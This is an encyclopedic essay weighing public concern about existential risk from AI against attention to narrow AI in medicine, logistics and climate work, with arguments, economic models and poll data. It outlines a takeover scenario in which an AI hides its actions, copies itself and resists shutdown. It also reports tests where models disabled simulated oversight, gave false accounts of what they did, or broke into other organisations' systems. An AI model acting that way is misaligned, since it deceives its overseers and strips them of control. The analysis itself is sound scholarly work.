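# Public understanding of AI existential risk compared with the attention given to AI in medicine, logistics and climate work

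## Narrow AI, general AI and existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both wrote about humans losing control of machines. Staff in hospitals, delivery depots and weather offices now use more limited AI to read scans, plan routes and forecast storms.

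For more than twenty years, people who take the extinction scenario seriously have complained that almost nobody else thinks about it. Since about 2015, others have complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from the systems already in use and the damage they do. The two sides often mean different things by "AI" and "risk", so it helps to define both terms before judging either complaint.

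### Two kinds of system

Narrow AI does one task or works in one field. In medicine, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University scans hospital patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts the clinician. In logistics, the parcel company UPS uses a system called ORION to compute the order in which a driver should make the day's stops. In climate and weather work, GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. It then feeds each prediction back in to make the next one, until it has a ten-day forecast.

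General AI can do many kinds of intellectual work. The term covers systems ranging from the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to possible future systems beyond human ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, uses "general-purpose AI" for existing systems that perform a variety of tasks and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Most of the existential worry concerns AGI, although most people's experience of AI comes from existing systems.

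*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how general a model is by comparing it with a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models and their scores are now old, but the exercise treats generality as a matter of degree, which seems right. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) does the same with a series of levels, the highest of which run from competence in several different domains, through competence in most human cognitive domains, to competence in all of them.

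*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using human ability as the measure of general intelligence. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching an adult does not make a machine general, and that the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks would be a better measure. This is a fair point about the word "general", but it weakens the risk argument only slightly. Whether an AI system could overpower people depends on how it compares with them at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, not on whether either is general in an absolute sense.

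### What makes a risk existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning: a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition depends mainly on permanence, so Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. He judged that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential either.

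Extinction is only the clearest case of existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, listed three others: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise found that a definition based only on extinction leaves out cases that matter. With AI, the obvious example is a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them.

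Usage is looser than this in practice. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) uses "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably for its own purposes, and distinguishes both from "global catastrophic risk", a vaguer label for events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Polls that ask about extinction, catastrophe or a "threat to humanity" therefore measure three different beliefs, and their percentages are not directly comparable.

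Present harms are the damage AI already does or is about to do, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk is tied to general AI, but present harms come from both narrow and general systems. For example, a narrow system such as a sepsis alarm can work badly for some groups of patients, and a general system such as a chatbot can produce propaganda or take over a translator's work.

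### How a general system is supposed to become dangerous

The argument has several versions. The commonest runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build a system that can plan and act for long periods without help, and that outperforms people in most fields, perhaps including AI research itself.
2. Training leaves the system with a goal that its developers did not intend.
3. People give it access to things that matter, such as computing infrastructure, money or power grids, because it is useful and because competitors are doing the same.
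4. Being switched off would defeat the goal, so the system acts to prevent that. It hides what it is doing, copies itself elsewhere, and blocks attempts to stop it, until nobody can regain control. If the goal leaves no room for human needs, people die or lose their future.

The second step can happen without malice, though many newcomers find it odd because it seems to require a wicked machine. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that fitted the training perfectly but was wrong. In a more dramatic example from 2002, Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who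 asked.

There is some laboratory evidence for the fourth step. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done, though this falls far short of an escape. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities the scenario requires, but that those capabilities were improving and nobody could say when they would become dangerous. Systems have improved a good deal since, so that judgement applies only to the systems of the time. Bengio and colleagues also reported that experts disagree. Some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

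In one variant, a person deliberately directs a system against human control, which removes the need for the second step. In another, people gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control without any machine seizing it.

In all but the last of these scenarios, a narrow system could not take the first step. GraphCast, for example, turns one set of numbers into another; it makes no plans and takes no actions. This is why the line between narrow and general AI matters to the debate, and why it is a problem that the line is hard to draw.

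### Hard cases

A general language model can be used to draft clinical notes. Software records the conversation between doctor and patient, and the model turns it into an entry for the medical record. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes broad adoption of such tools in 2025, with physicians in several hospital systems reporting up to 83% less time spent on notes. The task is narrow, but the model may be the same one used to write software and answer questions about philosophy. Spending on the model therefore counts as spending on general AI, even though a patient answering a survey about "AI in medicine" has the note-taking tool in mind.

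Existential risk depends on both the model and what people allow it to do. A model that can only produce drafts for a doctor to sign can do harm by getting a dose wrong, but it has no way to cause harm on a larger scale. If people give the same model a bank account and permission to run code, the risk assessment changes.

A warehouse robot controlled by a general model is also hard to classify as narrow or general. Older warehouse robots follow fixed paths and are clearly narrow, but Bengio and colleagues class robotics models such as Google's Gemini Robotics as general-purpose systems. As a practical test, the controller is general if the warehouse manager can give it a different job with a new sentence of instruction, even if it only ever moves boxes.

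The specialised weather model seems easier to classify. It may forecast better than any human being and still be narrow, since neither size nor skill makes a system general. Even so, usage varies. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks, such as finding the sites where a drug might bind. By that reasoning, a weather model that also served flood warnings and wind farms might qualify. But being adaptable within one science is much weaker than being able to do many kinds of intellectual work, and in the sense that matters for the four steps above, AlphaFold 3 and GraphCast are both narrow.

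Specialised models can outperform much broader ones, so narrow AI is not simply a primitive stage that general AI will make obsolete. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), beat the far broader Evo 2, which has 40 billion, at several tasks that involve predicting the effects of genetic variants. Investing money and talent in specialised systems is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

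Rock Health, an American firm that invests in digital health companies and tracks their funding, used to report deals for AI-enabled start-ups separately. Its *Q1 2026 funding overview* (2026) dropped the category because AI had become a standard part of how such companies build and deliver their products. That change removed the distinction between health companies with AI and those without it. The same overview also describes OpenAI and Perplexity, whose products rest on general models, launching health services for consumers, which blurs the line between narrow and general AI in the field people most often cite as an example of narrow AI. It is now harder than it was in 2024 to compare the money going to "medical AI" with the money going to general AI.

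### Two opposite complaints

The complaint that scholars neglect existential risk originally covered all such risks, not just AI. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter critical of his approach, his 2013 search of a research database found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

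In May 2014, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued in a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the danger of AI. They asked whether humanity would just promise to leave the lights on if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades. That December, Hawking drew a distinction very like the one between narrow and general AI. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that the primitive AI of the day, some of which helped him speak, was very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race.

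On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

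Bostrom's and Hawking's complaints were about research, while the Center for AI Safety's were about political priority and what people felt able to say. Only Bostrom explicitly called for greater public awareness, and he did so in passing.

The complaint of distraction is usually traced to Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) gives the short version of his remark: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In the longer, more careful original, from a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng allowed that overpopulation on Mars might one day be a serious problem, and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he said nobody could do productive work on it yet. As evidence that human-level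 AI was far off, he cited machine translation, which was then much worse than a human translator despite having far more text to learn from. That evidence no longer holds. By 2017 he had added a sharper charge, reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash the real problem of lost jobs. This charge, rather than the claim that the worry was premature, became central to the complaint.

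Criticism of the focus on long-term AI risk returned in force in 2023. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the University of Oxford, urged people to recognise when science fiction was posing as science. They wrote in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that dwelling on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to the people and the planet that AI affects now. Their examples included the water and energy that large language models consume, so they were not objecting to attention to general AI as such. *Nature* then published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly (2023) quote and oppose the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*, defending the discussion of existential risk that the editors wanted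 to set aside.

A sharper reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), had appeared the day after the statement was released. It argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This argument is strong against anyone who expects disaster next year, but weaker against someone who thinks the danger is further off and the preparations will take a long time. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, held roughly the latter position and said that it was not too early to set up institutions.

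Most of these critics wanted more attention for harms, and only some also defended the promise of specialised systems. One of these, writing in The Conversation (*Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential*), credited narrow AI with the potential to help against climate change, pandemics and inequality, and called general and superhuman AI speculative. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing extinction and present harms together. Experiments can test whether attention to one reduces attention to the other.

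The two complaints can also both be right, because a subject can fill the newspapers for months while very few people are paid to work on it. Bostrom was counting academic papers. Nature's editors were writing in a summer when, as Price and Connelly note, the question had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

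## What it means to underweight a risk

To underweight a risk is to give it less concern, or fewer resources, than it deserves by some standard. The claim that the public underweights existential risk from AI is hard to check because the people who make it rarely name the standard. Bostrom's comparison of paper counts, for example, showed that scholars had written less about human extinction than about dung beetles, but not how much they should have written.

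Set out as an argument, the complaint has four premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a substantial probability of existential catastrophe.
2. A risk of that size deserves a certain weight.
3. People give it less weight than that.
4. Narrow AI gets the attention instead.

Premises 1 to 3 would be enough to show that people underweight the risk. Premise 4 adds a separate claim about where people's attention went instead.

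### Objections to the premises

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has good grounds for the probability in premise 1. Car insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining the physics of impacts with the frequency of small ones, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and a good track record can't show that their judgement of such risks is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart by a standard scoring rule would take something like a hundred million forecasts,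 so a forecaster could put one-in-a-million dangers at 1% for a whole career without anyone noticing.

This counts heavily against any exact figure, but premise 1 needs only a rough minimum. Shulman and Thornley make the same point in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* about their own case for spending, which often requires only that the risk exceed some low value. Ignorance does not support a figure near zero either. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how the two could be confident that restricting AI development would do more harm than good if forecasts are so unreliable. That seems a fair question. Without a reliable figure, premise 1 has to rest on the reasons for expecting trouble, such as the four steps described earlier, rather than on the authority of anyone's estimate.

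Premise 2 is weak because the size of a danger does not settle how much to do about it. If no amount of money would make the danger smaller, spending on it is a waste, however terrible the outcome. The best answer to this objection is that research is usually how people find out whether they can reduce a danger. That justifies some spending at the start, but not any particular amount.

Premise 3 treats "people" as a single body, but a society can take a risk seriously even if most of its members never think about it. A small number of astronomers, for example, watch for asteroids on everyone else's behalf. Shulman and Thornley explain why this division of labour may not arise. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who works for one bears a large part of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians have little to gain by raising the subject. Public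 concern may therefore matter mainly because it helps get specialists hired.

The word "instead" in premise 4 implies a trade-off. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes the same trade-off in reverse. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined this complaint by asking whether each supposed effect of such talk exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. One supposed effect is more investment in AI. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the growth. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had produced both the investment and the worry. The extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk works at the Future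 of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but the questions are still good ones.

The premise that attention to AI in medicine, logistics and climate work comes at the expense of attention to existential risk needs defending. A radiologist who trains a system to read scans would not otherwise be studying how to control a superintelligence, and the hospital would not otherwise have given the money to a safety laboratory. The premise is more plausible where a fixed amount of time or money has to be divided, as in a minister's diary or a foundation's budget for AI.

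### Four standards for what a risk deserves

Most of the disagreement is hidden in the word "deserves" in premise 2. It can mean at least four things.

Underweighting a risk can mean thinking it less likely than experts do. This is easy to check with a survey, but it concerns only belief, and someone can agree with the experts exactly without giving the risk any further thought. The definition also requires experts who agree. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a concerned group's estimate was 250 times a sceptical group's. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers may be the wrong people to ask, since one reason people enter the field is a belief that AI will transform the world.

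Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. To calculate it for human extinction, the American judge Richard Posner priced extinction at $600 trillion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about attempts to stop a particle accelerator through the courts, explains how he got this figure. Posner used what people will pay to avoid very small risks of death to derive a price of $50,000 per life, or $300 trillion for everyone alive. He then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future generations. However, workers' behaviour suggests that they value their own lives at around $5 million, which would make the total a hundred times larger. Counting deaths instead of dollars avoids this problem, but the problem returns when someone has to set a budget.

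Economists would more naturally ask what another dollar or another hour of work would achieve. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a society that can either consume its income or use some of it to make extinction less likely. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1%. The probability of extinction is δ, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses a risk of 1%, a life worth 180 years of consumption and a deliberately low η of 0.01, which makes the right-hand side 1.8%. The formula multiplies the expected loss, δ × V, by η, so the budget can be very small even when the expected loss is enormous, if η is small.

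The central case in Jones's full model assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk stays at 1% but spending is five times less effective, the best policy is to spend nothing. Across 10 million runs with randomly drawn assumptions, the best figure averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of runs. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how well money reduces this risk. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Lashkari (2023) pointed to "huge uncertainty" about such parameters, but treated it as a difficulty to work with rather than a reason to abandon the question.

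Growiec and Prettner (2025) are much more confident in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where they call the underinvestment in safety "colossal". They calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to eliminate the risk, even if its probability is at the low end of experts' estimates, whereas actual safety spending is close to zero as a share of the world economy. Their conclusion is too quick, because being willing to pay 10% for guaranteed safety doesn't justify paying 10% for research that may not work, and their calculation has no equivalent of Jones's η.

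The last standard is democratic preference, under which a risk deserves what the public would choose to give it. Shulman and Thornley use a version of this standard that governments already apply to road safety. Officials estimate what citizens will pay for a slightly lower chance of dying, by asking them or by looking at choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher wages. They use these estimates to calculate the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.8 million in 2021.

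Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. That would save 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million Americans. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at a cautious $7 million each, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The package costs less than $400 billion, so its benefits exceed its cost. But AI accounts for at most about $10 billion of that cost, so the calculation does not show how much spending on AI risk alone is justified.

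The method is also only partly democratic, because it uses the value citizens place on their own lives but takes the probability from experts. In an opinion poll, citizens make both judgements at once, and they may rank AI low. If the poll is the standard, the public by definition cannot underweight the risk, although its government can. Shulman and Thornley think campaigners should remedy public ignorance of the risk, but they insist that governments should not override what citizens want.

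The sacrifices people actually make to reduce a risk are another guide to how much they value reducing it. Jones notes that Americans in effect gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but concedes that few people think this was the ideal amount.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people over the next century. The expected loss is 80 million deaths. Suppose also that a narrow medical system, such as a very good sepsis alarm, saves 100,000 lives a year, or 10 million over the century. By expected loss, the AI risk is eight times as important. The medical system is more important by this measure if the probability of extinction is below 0.125%, which is 10 million divided by 8 billion.

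Comparing the size of a problem with the size of an achievement is a poor way to decide where the next dollar should go. Suppose $1 billion of safety research would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. That would save one ten-thousandth of 8 billion people in expectation, or 800,000 lives, at $1,250 each. If the same $1 billion would bring a medical AI system to more hospitals and save 2 million patients, at $500 each, the hospitals would be the better use of the money, even though extinction is the larger problem. If it would save only 400,000 patients, the research would be the better use.

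A public could agree with the experts on 1%, spend nothing on safety and, after hearing all these figures, still prefer to fund the hospitals. It would be giving the risk the right weight if the standard is agreement with experts or its own informed preference, but too little if the standard is expected loss. If the standard is the value of the next billion, the public would be right if the hospitals would save 2 million people and wrong if they would save 400,000. A survey that finds little concern about AI therefore cannot establish underweighting until someone has chosen among these standards.

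### Multiplying a guess

The 1% in the example is arbitrary, and real estimates differ enough to change whether the AI risk or the medical system ranks higher. The sceptical group in the study that Lohn cites put the risk at 0.1%, which gives 8 million expected deaths, fewer than the 10 million lives the medical system saves. The concerned group put it at 25%, which gives 2 billion. Expected deaths are proportional to the probability, so a 250-fold disagreement about the risk becomes a 250-fold disagreement about how much priority it should get.

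The average of a range of risk estimates is the right number for calculating expected deaths, but it may not be very informative about the risk itself. Suppose a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Expected deaths are 800,000 in the first case and 800 million in the second, which average to about 400 million, or 5% of the world's population. Yet the person is certain that the risk is not 5%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates makes this complaint about estimates that span several orders of magnitude. He gives a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but prefers to present the whole distribution, which is a sensible way to describe the risk.

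Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would replace a single probability with two numbers, "Belief" and "Plausibility". Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Based on the sides you have seen, you might also estimate the probability as 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and with AI the gap is very wide. An expert who says 25% might have solid evidence for 25% and against the rest, or almost no evidence either way. Policymakers would want to know which, but they could not decide whether to fund the laboratory or the hospital from two widely separated numbers alone.

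One proposal for choosing under that much ignorance is to aim for a good enough outcome. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this robust satisficing, which means deciding what would be satisfactory and then picking the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In the example, that might mean extending the medical system and paying for some safety research, a combination that nobody would badly regret whether the risk is 0.1% or 25%. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses whether such a rule depends on probabilities after all. It is hard to see how it could avoid them entirely, because anyone who lists the circumstances a plan must survive has to leave out the absurd ones, mostly meaning those that are very improbable.

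Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who challenged them asked that the policies also do good if the risk is high, which seems a reasonable addition. Their deeper objection is political: a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give restrictions on openly released AI models as an example. This is a serious argument against prohibitions, but it is much weaker against research grants and does not apply to whether private citizens should worry.

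### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

If expected loss is the standard, a large enough loss can outweigh anything, however unlikely it is. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the problem. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only 0.1% less likely to work, so each looks worth taking. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that had less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

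Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of very large outcomes has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. It may be timid, sometimes refusing a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Ordinary expected-value reasoning is reckless unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. When it is applied to extinction, the interests of people who might live in the future can outweigh the needs of everyone alive today, because there could be so many future people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

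The objection holds against arguments that need trillions of future people to make a minute probability matter, but not against the example above. That example counts only people now alive, and 1% is not minute. Shulman and Thornley put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear, biological or AI catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Jones also gives future generations no value in his central case. However, counting only people now alive ignores permanence, which was Bostrom's whole point. A disaster that left ten thousand survivors to rebuild would count as almost exactly as bad as extinction.

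One person's effect on a risk is small even when the risk is not. Some philosophers would round very small probabilities down to zero, which resolves the devil example but has odd results here. Somebody who gives $1,000 to the safety programme in the example lowers the risk by one in ten billion. If a million such donors each round their effect down to zero and give nothing, a programme that would save 800,000 people in expectation goes unfunded. Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that the case for caring about the distant future holds even if people ignore small probabilities.

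Another way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point more years or more wealth hardly matter. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner can accept ordinary economic growth or build an AI that kills everyone at once with probability p and otherwise brings growth of 30% a year. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W<sub>A</sub> = W<sub>0</sub>, where W<sub>A</sub> is total well-being in the rich future and W<sub>0</sub> is total well-being in the ordinary one. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, and so has no ceiling, the planner will accept an extinction risk of up to 45%. With a ceiling and the degree of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner think realistic, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%, and with somewhat more risk aversion it is about 0.001%. They advise caution about these results because economists have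 little idea how people's attitudes to ordinary risks carry over to extinction.

A limit on how good outcomes can be makes the planner careful, but a limit on how bad they can be would have the opposite effect and is harder to defend. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful that badness has a limit. An extra year of a miserable life seems no less bad when many such years came before it.

### The claims of living patients

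A doctor who treats a sepsis patient can save a life that day. The billion dollars of safety research in the example has a one in ten thousand chance of saving everyone, and otherwise has no effect on who survives. People can reasonably feel that a sick person's claim to treatment is stronger than everyone's claim to slightly better odds of survival.

The medical system also gives each person only a small improvement in the odds, about one in 80,000, because nobody knows in advance which 100,000 people it will save this year. The research would improve each person's odds by one in 10,000, the same improvement as eight years of the medical system, and the people it protects include the patients. Someone might still prefer being sure that some people benefit to having a larger benefit on average, and nobody can show by arithmetic that this preference is mistaken.

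Health services also apply a stricter test than transport departments. They often judge a treatment by its cost per quality-adjusted life-year, a year of life adjusted for the patient's health. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted year, Shulman and Thornley's package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At the $50,000 that American analysts often cite, it would be worth half that and fail as a whole, although Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would pass. These figures assume the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more realistic, which would make the benefits five times larger and the package good value even at $50,000 per year.

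The patients' claim is strongest against a policy that gives future generations almost unlimited weight. Shulman and Thornley reject such a policy. It would justify cutting many kinds of medical care and delaying new cures, and they expect voters would not accept it. They would spend as much as living people would pay for their own safety, plus whatever those people would give out of moral concern for the future. Even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, enough for extensive refuges where survivors could begin to rebuild.

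Not all patients benefit from caution. In earlier work, Jones found that people might sensibly accept fairly large risks to get advanced AI if it would lower death rates. Someone with a currently incurable disease may want general AI sooner even if they fully understand the danger.

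## How many people know of the risk and believe in it

Agreement with experts is the easiest of the four standards to check, but it requires a figure for what the public believes. In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who appeared to take the danger seriously ranged from 27% to 73%. Opinion changed during the year, but much of the range comes from differences in the questions pollsters asked.

### Naming, agreeing and worrying

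Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI themselves when a pollster asks what could cause human extinction. Prompted belief is the share who agree that AI could threaten humanity when the question suggests it. Stated concern is the share who say the possibility worries them.

An open question is the strictest test because people have to think of AI themselves. Someone who first thinks of nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic can give those three answers without denying that AI is a risk. In a prompted question, the pollster supplies the idea, so people only have to judge it and can agree without effort.

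Concern depends on both how likely an outcome seems and how bad it would be, so a person who gives extinction by AI one chance in a thousand can still be very concerned about it. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction and measured likelihood and concern separately. For AI, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely but only 42% were concerned, perhaps because there seems little point in worrying about it.

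The same poll suggests that naming a danger creates some of the concern. Before being asked about any particular cause, 43% of people said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned that AI would cause it, and 66% that nuclear weapons would. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race also fears its end. YouGov attributed the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it.

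A quarter of respondents were also concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine causes. Some people apparently worry about almost any cause they are shown. The 46% concerned about AI was well above both figures, but they make it less impressive.

### People who name AI themselves

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about the danger, has asked Americans an open question five times since December 2022. It asks them to list, from most to least probable, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who lists AI counts as aware. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The participants are 300 US adults fluent in English whom the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

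The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

With samples this small, chance alone can move the result by several points. If both of the last two surveys had 300 participants, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037

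or about 3.7 percentage points. The 10-point rise is 2.7 times as large, so it is probably real, but the usual 95% range runs from about 3 points to 17. By the same method, the 3-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be chance. The rise from 7% to 34% over the whole period could not.

This arithmetic assumes that the participants are a random sample of the population, but people who take online studies for money are not. They may well use AI more than other Americans. In the April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, against 37% of people who never used them. That would make 34% too high for the country as a whole. The bias matters less for the trend, as long as Prolific attracts the same sort of people each time. The Existential Risk Observatory does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own, and admits that some participants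 give careless or contradictory answers.

YouGov asks people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, a format halfway between an open question and a prompt. In Britain, the share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17% in 2023 (YouGov, 2023). Nuclear war was far ahead at 55%. In a later YouGov survey of nine Western countries, 9% to 16% of people in each country chose AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

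These shares are lower than the Observatory's recent ones, even though a list of options reminds people of AI, perhaps because it also reminds them of other threats. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the question to 1,128 American citizens that August, the options included a meteor or asteroid, which people might never think of without a list. The Observatory's hundred-year limit probably also raises AI's share, because it rules out slow or very rare disasters. The unusual sample may explain the rest of the difference.

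In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from November 2023, only 18% of Britons said they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up. Half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs. These figures had hardly changed since the spring, although Britain was hosting the AI summit at Bletchley Park that week and newspapers were carrying many warnings about extinction.

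### The polls of autumn 2026

Several events in the summer of 2026 might have changed people's minds. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a senior safety researcher at one of the two companies then said publicly that there was a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI.

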